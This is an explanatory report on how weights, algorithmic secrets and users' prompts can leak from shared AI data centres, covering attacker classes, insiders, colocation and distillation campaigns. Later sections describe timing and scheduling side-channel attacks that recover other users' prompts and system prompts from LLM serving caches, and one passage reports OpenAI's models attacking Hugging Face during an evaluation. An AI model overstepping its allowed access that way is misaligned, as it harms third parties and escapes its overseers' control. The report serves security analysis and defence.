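# Leakage of model weights and inference data from shared AI data centres: what it means for national security and safety

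## What an AI data centre shares, and what can leak from it

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Its most expensive parts are accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Many companies that need accelerators rent them, and the owners want to keep them busy, so several parties' models and data can end up sharing chips, servers, networks or floor space. A customer running work on shared infrastructure is a tenant, and any other customer on it is a co-tenant.

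Much of the value in an AI data centre is in its data. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Inference data is what passes through a model in use: prompts, outputs, hidden reasoning, cached intermediate results, and metadata such as timing and length. Spies have reasons to want both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of sites that train frontier models (the most capable models of their time), lists capable state actors and sophisticated insiders among the threats. It predicts that the danger will grow as the models improve.

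### One prompt, four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone connects the centre to the outside world. The management zone holds the software and staff tools used to run and monitor the machines. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the data storage zone holds datasets, documents and model files. NIST first defined these zones for scientific supercomputers, and the draft adapts them to AI.

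Suppose a lawyer pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks whether a clause is enforceable. The text arrives at an AI gateway in the access zone. The gateway counts tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), enforces usage limits, and can filter the request for sensitive content. Guo and Tomlinson add that security and audit rules often require operators to log both requests and replies. A second copy of the contract may therefore exist before the model processes it.

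Next, a scheduler decides where to send the request. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling, describes a large service as a collection of GPU instances, each with its own copy of the model, and a front-end scheduler that sends each request to one of them. The choice can depend on how busy each instance is and, in the design presented in *Cascade* (2026), on whether an instance already holds reusable work from an earlier request with the same opening.

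That reusable work is the key-value (KV) cache, the intermediate results a language model stores so that it does not have to recompute them for text it has already processed. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) describes the computation in two stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass and produces a cache entry for every token. In the decode stage, it generates the reply one token at a time, reading the entire cache and adding one entry for each new token.

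The lawyer's request usually shares the accelerator with other requests. Serving software groups requests into batches, and according to *ServeTwin* (2026), modern systems rebuild the batch at every step. A request joins only when enough memory is free for its cache. Otherwise it waits, or the system interrupts a request to make room. So the contract can be in the same chip's memory as strangers' prompts, and the speed of the answer depends partly on those strangers' requests.

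The cache is also far larger than the text it is computed from. *Vesta* reports a 10-gigabyte cache for a single 64,000-token request on a model called Hy3. By the rule of thumb of four characters per token, the text would take up about 250 kilobytes, roughly 40,000 times less.

*SMetric* (2026) explains that it is standard practice to keep caches for later requests that begin with the same words, since identical openings produce identical entries. Caches this large don't all fit in accelerator memory, so operators spread them over ordinary server memory, solid-state drives and memory elsewhere on the network. Many services also run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, which *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) says stops long prompts from delaying other people's replies. The cache then has to cross the network in the middle of a request. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system goes further. *Serving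 Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a design in which every AI chip can directly reach one common pool of memory, whichever stage it is working on.

If the lawyer's firm has connected its document archive, the system also retrieves relevant passages from the storage zone and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The reply then goes back through the gateway, which can filter and log it. The log entry and the cached results may both remain after the lawyer closes the window.

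### Who shares what with whom

In the most common form of sharing, many people use the same model, as the lawyer did. Their requests go to the same replicas, wait in the same queues and occupy the same accelerator memory. Often only the serving software separates one user's text from another's. Frontier models are shared this way too, because a replica that served one person at a time would waste most of its capacity.

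Several tenants can also share one accelerator, each running its own model and code. Guo and Tomlinson note that operators may allocate fractions of an accelerator to get more use out of it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into partitions, with hardware barriers intended to isolate them. In an intermediate case, customers share one base model but each adds private weights using LoRA, a method of adapting a model with a small set of extra weights. *LLMs in Cloud* includes "multi-tenant LoRA managers" in its description of a serving system.

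Dividing a chip suits small models and development work, but not frontier models. If a frontier model's weights fill about a terabyte and one accelerator holds at most a few hundred gigabytes, each copy of the model needs several accelerators, so the developer has no reason to rent a fraction of one.

In other cases, tenants have separate accelerators but share the server or network around them. Their programs may run on the same host processor, or send traffic through the same switches and storage. Virtual machines or containers use software to isolate each tenant's programs, but Guo and Tomlinson list the risk that an attacker breaks out of one to reach the host or neighbouring memory. Even a tenant that rents whole servers depends on the operator's management equipment. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine,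 change its start-up settings and read its temperature and power draw, whatever operating system the tenant has installed.

Finally, in colocation, several companies rent space for their own servers in one building. They can do this without sharing any computers, but they do share the power supply, the cooling, the corridors and some of the people who work there. NIST's four zones don't cover the building, its power and cooling systems or its staff, which Guo and Tomlinson leave to a companion effort.

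Frontier developers tend to reserve accelerators in bulk, which keeps other tenants off their chips but leaves much of the other sharing in place. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre is an example. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would use all of the site's capacity. That meant more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the new capacity would serve subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. No other company rents those chips, but a great many subscribers share them, and SpaceX, which owns the chips and the building, develops competing models.

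Exclusive use can also be temporary, so two tenants can share a chip by using it at different times. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, either side can cancel the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. GPUs that had held Claude's weights would then return to their owner. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears a GPU's memory after a task, the next tenant may find remnants of sensitive data there.

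The rest of Anthropic's capacity is spread across many hosts. Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*, count dozens of contracts, with former cryptocurrency miners and data-centre start-ups as well as the big cloud companies. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, and that they may "gain insight" into its operations and computing needs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They can do this without hacking, because a host knows how much capacity a customer orders and when.

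Anthropic is also setting up data centres under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. The programme reduces its dependence on competitors, but according to Forlini, outside partners will still secure the sites and manage them day to day.

Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, so some customers' prompts may pass through a cloud company's service before reaching the model.

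A developer also shares computing capacity among its own workloads. Anthropic describes its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Together, Anthropic's machines hold customers' prompts, released models and unfinished research. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the capacity, so outsiders cannot tell how often these are on the same machines.

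### Four things that can leak

The Foundation for American Innovation lists weights, proprietary algorithms and training data as the assets of a training site. A site that serves users also holds the content of their inference data and gives off signs of how the model behaves. Weights, algorithmic knowledge, inference content and signs of behaviour matter most where parties share machines, and they differ enormously in size.

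Model weights are the largest item that can leak. Guo and Tomlinson describe a shift towards lower-precision number formats such as FP8, which uses eight bits, or one byte, per number. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte in FP8 and two in a 16-bit format. Developers of closed frontier models seldom publish the number of weights, so a terabyte is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Copies of the weights exist in each replica, in storage, and in checkpoints, which are snapshots that developers save during training. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model.

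Algorithmic knowledge is knowing how to build such a model. It covers the architecture, the mix of training data, the training recipe and the experiments that failed. It has no fixed size, because the code may run to megabytes while the key idea may fit in one sentence that an employee can remember.

Inference content is text, or images and files where a model accepts them. A page of English takes up about three kilobytes, an ordinary prompt a few kilobytes, and a long contract with its attachments a few hundred.

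Signs of model behaviour are smaller still. Whether the model refused a request is at most one bit of information. Identifying one topic among a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An observer might also learn which model answered or how long the reply was. This is partial leakage, in which fragments or indirect signs get out but not the full text or weights.

| What leaks | Typical size | Example |
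|---|---|---|
| Weights | About a terabyte | A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights |
| Algorithmic knowledge | One sentence to some megabytes | A training recipe, or the code that carries it out |
| Content of inference data | A few kilobytes per prompt | A contract clause and a question about it |
| Signs of model behaviour | One bit to a few dozen bits | A refusal, a topic, the identity of the model |

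The size of a secret determines how it can leak. A hidden channel carrying one kilobyte per second would leak a three-kilobyte prompt in three seconds and a refusal almost instantly, but it would take a billion seconds, or nearly 32 years, to leak a terabyte of weights.

The categories also overlap, because a small clue can narrow down the possibilities for a larger secret. In a standard design, for example, the bytes the KV cache needs per token equal 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where heads are parallel units within each layer. *Vesta*'s figure for Hy3 works out at roughly 160 kilobytes per token. A model with 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and one byte per number would match that figure, as would the same model with 40 layers and two bytes per number. Someone who learned only the cache size per token could not tell these two designs apart,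 but could rule out many others.

### How information gets across

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that lets an observer infer secrets without the victim's cooperation. A neighbour, for example, can tell from a house's electricity meter that somebody is home. In a data centre, the observer might use power draw or the time a reply takes to begin. When a cache already holds the opening of a request, the model skips that part of the work and can start its answer sooner, so a quick start may be a sign that somebody sent the same words earlier.

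A covert channel is a hidden path over which a cooperating sender signals to a receiver across an isolation boundary. In a data centre, a malicious program that can read a secret but has no permitted way to send it out might keep a chip busy to send a one and leave it idle to send a zero, while a partner program sharing the hardware reads the message by measuring the slowdown.

The same physical effect can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. An attacker using a side channel needs no program to send the secret, but can learn only what the victim's work happens to reveal. A covert channel lets the attacker choose what to transmit, but only after getting a program into a position to read the secret.

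Leak, theft and breach are likewise different events, although news reports often swap the words. A leak occurs when information crosses a boundary it should not cross, whether or not anybody notices or keeps it. Theft is the deliberate taking of information by someone with no right to it. A breach is a failure of access control: someone gets into a system, or a part of it, without permission, and may leave with nothing. (Data-protection law often uses "breach" more broadly and includes accidental disclosure.)

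Data that one tenant leaves in a GPU's memory has leaked once the next tenant can read it, even if that tenant's program overwrites it unread. If the next tenant searches for the data and saves a copy, that is theft. Neither requires a breach, since the tenant used only memory it had paid for. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it the other's abilities, can also happen without a breach. Guo and Tomlinson class it as theft of intellectual property when an attacker uses it to clone a model, even though the attacker may send only queries that the gateway accepts as legitimate.

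## Who might attack, and from what position

What an attacker can take from an AI data centre depends on the attacker's resources and starting position. A poorly paid technician with a key to the server room may start with more access than a large intelligence service that has only an internet connection.

### Five classes of attacker

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, about how someone might steal a model's weights. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking access controls and bypassing them. The other five cover AI-specific methods (such as distillation), harder routes into data and networks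 (such as wiretaps and side channels), physical intrusion, tampering through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Attackers have already used the great majority of these vectors against real systems, though not necessarily against AI companies.

RAND also sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access the attackers have. It defines each security level by the class of attack a system at that level should withstand.

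| Class | Comparable operation | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professional | One capable hacker, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or one insider with far less money but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
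| OC4: standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 specialists, for a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, for years, with skills ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND says that a system at one of its four lower security levels can "likely" thwart all or most attacks of the corresponding class, but it gives no probability for "likely". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, criticises this omission. It also quotes one developer's even vaguer commitment to security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". Systems that stop 60 per cent and 99 per cent of attempts could both meet such a commitment. RAND is less confident about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations, and in 2024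 it judged that nobody could yet achieve that level.

SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, which is a bigger problem than SL2's wording. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

For each vector, RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation of each class would succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). They assumed the target was an average technology company with little more than SL1 protection. They counted an operation as a success if it made real progress towards obtaining the weights, even if the attacker did not yet have them.

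The scores therefore need careful reading, because an attacker's overall chance of success also depends on the number of attempts and the number of steps. An attack with a 20 per cent chance of success has an 89 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). But a theft that takes three steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, works only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

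The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Some of their widest disagreement was about side channels, which are a particular worry where strangers share hardware. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The 2024 framework covers only weight theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to algorithmic knowledge, with 44 attack vectors, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* includes inference data in a design for SL5 sites. Stealing a prompt will often require less capability than stealing weights, because one person's password may open that person's whole chat history. RAND estimated that even an amateur has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success with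 social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access.

### Three parties with reasons to distrust one another

The attacker may be one of the parties the data centre serves, or the company that runs it. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma", a term they take from an NVIDIA white paper. Users want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators have to protect the data centre from malicious code that tenants may bring in.

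These aims conflict because protecting one party tends to require seeing something that another party wants to hide. A model's owner needs records of prompts and replies to catch a customer who is distilling the model, and Guo and Tomlinson call such logging a key first step. But the logs will also contain the contract that the lawyer pasted into a chatbot. An operator could look for malicious code by inspecting the programs on its servers, but a model owner won't want the operator to look inside the program that loads the weights.

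Confidential computing is meant to prevent the data centre operator from accessing tenants' model weights and inference data, which helps users and model owners. It also makes it harder for the operator to see what its tenants are doing.

### Customers and network observers

Almost anyone can become an ordinary customer by opening an account on a model's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts to the model. A customer can ask what they like, keep the answers and time the replies, but the weights stay on the developer's machines. In 2024 RAND estimated that model extraction, an attempt to recover the model itself through its answers, had at most a 20 per cent chance of success for OC1 to OC3 and 40 to 60 per cent even for OC5. RAND was more concerned about prompts that make the serving software run an attacker's code, and gave a crime syndicate (OC3)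 a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success with them.

Distillation needs no such break-in, and there is much more evidence of attempts. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based AI firms of using industrial-scale campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that such campaigns also aim to understand how a model reasons.

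OpenAI says that one campaign to extract its model's hidden reasoning began in early July 2026. At the peak, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI заявила, что поймала китайский стартап Moonshot AI на дистилляции скрытых рассуждений* (2026), a Russian-language news article, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests in two days. That is fewer than four requests per account on average, so a per-account limit would have done little to stop it. The customers got the model to reveal its hidden reasoning in visible replies, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

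OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people affiliated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi assistant, but was not sure that one actor was behind all of it. OpenAI says it found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had completely suppressed the campaign by 28 July.

An attacker who is a customer can do more if the service has flaws. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* on a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The security company Xint said the flaw had let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. The researchers were demonstrating the flaw, and the benefit to China in the headline is only a possibility.

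One person with an OC1 budget can start querying a model. Coordinating thousands of accounts looks more like the work of an OC3 attacker, the class in which RAND puts industrial espionage organisations. These classes do not indicate how much of a model's ability such a campaign can copy.

A network observer could be whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi, an employer, an internet provider or an agency tapping a cable. Encryption normally hides the words, but the observer can still see when data packets travel and how large they are. These patterns can reveal aspects of the model's behaviour, such as the length of a reply and perhaps its topic.

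Attackers at OC1 or OC2 can monitor a local network. Tapping major lines is harder. RAND estimated that eavesdropping and wiretaps had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success at OC3 and 60 to 80 per cent at OC4.

Developers now connect distant data centres to train a single model, so some network links carry much more than one person's chat. Guo and Tomlinson warn that these connections expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept the traffic. If the encryption failed, an attacker might get parts of an unfinished model.

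### The co-tenant and the next rack

A co-tenant already has permission to run code on hardware that other customers use, while an outside hacker has to gain that access. It can look for data left in memory, measure how other customers' work slows its own, or try to escape from its container or virtual machine. An escape could give it access to prompts, private data and smaller models. It is less likely to reach frontier weights, because frontier developers usually reserve whole accelerators.

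How capable an attacker must be depends on how well the operator maintains its software. RAND gave an OC2 attacker a 60 to 80 per cent chance of exploiting a known flaw that the victim had failed to patch. It gave the same attacker a 20 to 40 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a new flaw, and an OC3 attacker a 60 to 80 per cent chance. For side-channel attacks, it put the chance of success at no more than 20 per cent for attackers up to OC3. But RAND was considering the theft of weights, and an attacker who only wants to learn whether a model refused a request, or what topic a user asked about, needs far less information.

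A customer who reserves a whole server is still at risk from its earlier tenants. Guo and Tomlinson warn about attacks on the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI), the low-level software that starts a server. A tenant with full control of a "bare-metal" machine, rented without the provider's virtualisation layer, may be able to plant malicious code in the UEFI. Such code can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard drive. If the operator missed it, the next tenant could load a frontier model onto a compromised server.

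In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that even colocation, where tenants use separate servers, puts a rival close enough to steal a developer's data. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman built AI tools for several federal agencies. They write that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant that must obey Beijing's intelligence laws.

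The main concern is old-fashioned spying by people with physical access. Short-term contractors swap servers and do routine maintenance. A tenant or technician with regular access could get past keycard doors and cameras, hide a surveillance device nearby, or replace a part with one that sends information elsewhere. Landlords rarely tell tenants who else is on the floor. American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space in the same South-East Asian markets, so a developer may have little choice about who its neighbours are.

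Shah and Feldman estimate that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. The share of capacity is the better guide to exposure, because the share of data centres counts a small building the same as a huge one. Neither figure measures how many of these sites hold frontier models.

They don't offer a documented case in which a tenant stole weights or prompts from a neighbouring rack. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned data facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 because it was near a nuclear missile base. The officials feared surveillance of the base, so the case provides little evidence about the danger to another company's servers.

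Shah and Feldman also mention flaws in virtualisation software and GPUs that let one tenant see into another's environment. These flaws matter when tenants share a machine, but companies in neighbouring racks may not share one. The flaws Shah and Feldman mention in cooling and management systems are more relevant to colocation.

A developer that rents racks abroad to answer local customers faster is a more likely example of the situation Shah and Feldman fear than the frontier training run they describe. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators, enough to fill a site. Serving users takes much less space, and one rented rack may hold a complete copy of a frontier model.

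A tenant would still find it difficult to get from its own rack to a neighbour's. RAND gave OC3 attackers a 60 to 80 per cent chance of planting a portable device at an average technology company, but at most a 20 per cent chance of evading physical access controls. It gave OC4 attackers a 40 to 60 per cent chance of evading those controls. A lease gives a tenant a reason to be in the building, but not access to other tenants' cages. Reaching those might require OC4 capacity, though OC3 would be enough with the help of a willing technician.

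This route is plausible, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it against AI companies. The lack of evidence is less reassuring because a well-hidden device is hard to find.

### Insiders, operators, suppliers and governments

Insiders include data centre technicians, the cloud company's administrators and the developer's researchers. RAND puts insiders in its OC3 category, alongside crime syndicates, because defending against either takes about the same investment, even though an insider may have hardly any money. What insiders can reach depends on their jobs. A technician handles drives and servers, an administrator may be able to read logged prompts, and a researcher may remember how to build the model.

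An outside organisation can also recruit or plant an insider. RAND estimated that OC3 and OC4 attackers would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success with bribes, and the same chance with extortion. Placing a job candidate inside the company looked harder, with experts estimating a chance of at most 20 per cent for OC3 attackers, 40 to 60 per cent for OC4 and more than 80 per cent for OC5.

People matter even more for algorithmic knowledge, which they can take with them in their heads. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence, the use of people to get information, as the highest-priority threat. Some employees give away secrets unintentionally, in casual conversations or at conferences. Attackers in every class could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and careless former employees, because these openings depend on the defender's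 mistakes.

Publicly, there are only opinions about whether foreign spies already work at the leading developers. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, is "90% sure" that they do. The article offers no evidence for that figure. Coxon also says that the companies do little security vetting, a claim outsiders could check more easily than the presence of a spy.

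Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because they can act autonomously within the systems their operators have given them access to.

A data-centre operator already controls the machines. It may see how much capacity each tenant uses, and without protection such as confidential computing it may be able to read prompts and weights from memory. Contracts, the law and the prospect of losing every other customer deter the company from abusing this access. A rogue employee acting alone would instead fall into OC3.

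An outsider might also gain some of the operator's powers through the baseboard management controllers, which staff use to restart and monitor servers. These controllers have had flaws that leaked credentials, gave full remote access or opened a route into the host machine.

Hardware suppliers have access to the equipment before the data centre opens. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors, and that the rush for AI hardware has left the supply chain poorly secured. In principle, a compromised part could expose any data that passes through it, including weights and prompts.

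RAND gave OC3 attackers a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights through the services and equipment that a company uses. Tampering with the hardware itself is harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found it much less feasible for OC1 and OC2 attackers, since it takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long-running operation. Secretly changing a chip's design would probably take an OC4 or OC5 attacker.

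The government of the country where the data centre stands can use all these positions. It may be able to order the operator to cooperate, tap the lines, put pressure on staff or seize the servers. When scoring states, RAND mostly assumes a foreign power acting in secret, and it warns that weights will be significantly harder for companies to protect where the intelligence services operate against domestic targets. The extreme case is an open military takeover, which the experts put at no more than 20 per cent up to OC4 and 20 to 40 per cent at OC5.

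RAND scored only the theft of weights, so the classes given here for other assets are rough estimates based on the access each position provides.

| Position | Starting access | Main assets within reach | Capacity usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | Prompts, replies and their timing | Model abilities through distillation; hidden reasoning | OC1 for single queries; OC3 for a large campaign |
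| Network observer | Size and timing of encrypted traffic | Signs of model behaviour; more if encryption fails | OC1–OC2 on a local network; OC4 on major lines |
| Co-tenant | Own code on shared hardware | Neighbours' prompts, data and smaller models | OC2 with a known flaw; OC3 with a new one |
| Colocation neighbour | The building and its shared services | Weights and prompts, if it can reach the other rack | OC3 with inside help; OC4 without |
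| Technician or other insider | Equipment, accounts or expert knowledge | Depends on the job; can include all four kinds | OC3 |
| Data-centre operator | Servers and management systems | Usage patterns; prompts and weights without added protection | OC3 for a rogue employee; no break-in for the company |
| Hardware supplier | Components and firmware before delivery | Potentially anything that passes through the part | OC3 for some equipment; OC4–OC5 for chips |
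| Host government | Legal powers, lines, staff and premises | Potentially everything on the site | OC4–OC5 |

### The public record

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of scientists, identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the best-known incidents of 2026, up to late October, was a confirmed theft of weights either. The distillation campaigns targeted model outputs, and the year's most prominent breach was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

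RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both companies had already given the weights to selected outsiders, so neither leak required breaking into a data centre.

The attackers at Hugging Face in July 2026 were AI models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had caused the incident during an evaluation. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help establish what the models had done in both companies' networks, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. RAND's classes are defined by people and budgets, so they have no obvious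 place for an AI model as the attacker.

According to a passage attributed to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure, so neither the attackers' data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company. Sending them to another company's model would have made them part of that company's inference data.

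Attackers have reached AI developers through shared software too. Guo and Tomlinson cite a malicious package called torchtriton, which in the last week of December 2022 got into test versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code in repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub. Attackers have also breached companies that host AI models. Microsoft confirmed in March 2022 that the hacking group Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code.

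One customer's data can be exposed to another without an attacker. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in an open-source library let some users see titles from other people's chat histories.

The record of incidents probably over-represents those that somebody noticed and had a reason to disclose. Users soon complain about a bug that shows them strangers' chat titles, but a developer might not notice stolen weights, because the thief takes a copy and the developer's own model keeps working. According to RAND, most operations by sophisticated, persistent attackers go on for years before anybody discovers them.

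## Leaks through the software that serves many users

Everyone who uses the same chatbot shares its serving software, so an attacker can learn about other users without renting a chip or breaking into a server. The attacker may need only an ordinary account or the ability to observe encrypted traffic.

### Why a repeated opening gets a faster answer

Requests with the same opening can reuse KV cache entries because each token's entry depends only on that token and the ones before it. Reuse therefore has to start at the first token, and it stops at the first token that differs. If one customer types a question above a contract and another sends the contract alone, the second request cannot reuse the first request's entries for the contract.

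*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the time saved by loading a token's stored entry instead of computing it, for a model with 7 billion weights on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Computing a new token takes about two operations per weight, or 14 billion, and the chip can perform 312 trillion a second, so each token takes at least 0.045 milliseconds. Loading a stored entry of about half a megabyte takes 0.35 microseconds, roughly 130 times less. The difference is too small to notice for one token, but over 5,000 tokens it comes to more than 0.2 seconds, which a program can measure even over the internet.

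That difference can disclose other people's text if the service shares its cache between customers. Suppose the lawyer pastes a draft merger agreement into a chatbot, and a rival bidder already has a copy. The bidder sends the same document and measures the time to first token, which is the wait before a reply begins. A short wait suggests that somebody else sent the document recently. The test doesn't identify the sender, and it works only if the bidder has the exact text.

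The attacker also has to act before the cached text expires. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists cache lifetimes of five minutes at Anthropic, five to ten minutes at OpenAI, an hour by default for Google's Gemini and hours to days at DeepSeek. Repeating a test is also unreliable because every test puts the tested text into the cache, so a second fast reply may only show that the attacker sent the text before.

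### Rebuilding prompts in the laboratory

An attacker who doesn't have the text can try to guess it one token at a time. A language model on the attacker's own machine generates likely next tokens, and the cache signal shows which one is right.

Song and colleagues tried this on system prompts, the instructions that an app's developer puts before every user's message. They ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights on two A100s, using the open-source serving software SGLang, and connected to it over a local network. With one timing per guess, they detected 88 per cent of matches but mistook 10 per cent of non-matches for matches. With ten timings per guess, they detected 99 per cent of matches and mistook 0.3 per cent of non-matches.

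Rebuilding a whole prompt was much harder than detecting a match. The study reports 89 per cent accuracy at about 111 queries per recovered token, but that figure is not the share of prompts recovered. In the 100 most successful of 200 cases, the attack recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, or about nine English words. The longest fragment had 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries. The guessing model was the weak point, even though the researchers had trained it on a public collection of similar system prompts. An unusual prompt would have been even harder to rebuild.

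*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the order of the replies instead of their speed. SGLang's scheduler prioritised requests that matched more of the cache, so the first reply revealed which of the attacker's guesses was closest. On one A100 running a Llama model with 13 billion weights, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the template around a user's input, 98 per cent when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95 per cent when the attacker knew neither.

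These figures count partial recovery as success. With no prior knowledge, the attack recovered an average of 81 per cent of the text, but it did much worse on irregular writing. Of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, it recovered 56 in full and 102 in part, and failed on 22.

An attacker who knows the template needs far fewer requests. Finding the token "Frank" in a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. An attacker who knew the template for calculating body mass index could recover the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 requests. Many business tools put the same fixed text around a few private details, and anyone who uses such a tool may be able to work out the fixed text.

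Wu and colleagues simulated the other users and did not try the attack on a public cloud. Recovery became much worse above 200 users because their cache entries pushed the victim's out of memory. Those 200 users together sent less than one request a second. A large service has far more traffic, but also far more memory. The attacker's request might also go to a different GPU from the victim's, but schedulers that look for a matching cache would make this less likely. More efficient models do not necessarily reduce the risk. On a newer Llama model with a more compact cache, the attack fully recovered all 153 prompts in one test set, because smaller entries stay in memory longer.

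Some services add a semantic cache, which stores whole replies and returns one when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. A stored reply arrives in milliseconds instead of seconds, and the attacker no longer needs to know the exact words of the old question. Song and colleagues built a chatbot with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and tried to find out whether a user had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. The attacker had to suspect both the name and the illness in advance. One probe detected 81.4 per cent of such requests, and five probes detected 95.4 per cent.

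With five probes, the average false-alarm rate was 5.6 per cent, but half of the questions used to calculate it had nothing to do with the subject. When the user had asked about the same person with a different illness, the rate was 15.2 per cent. The attack is therefore better at detecting that somebody asked about Alice's health than at identifying her illness.

### What commercial services shared

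In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and early October 2024. One of their accounts sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. They compared 250 response times for these partly matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Each test of a chat model cost less than $10.

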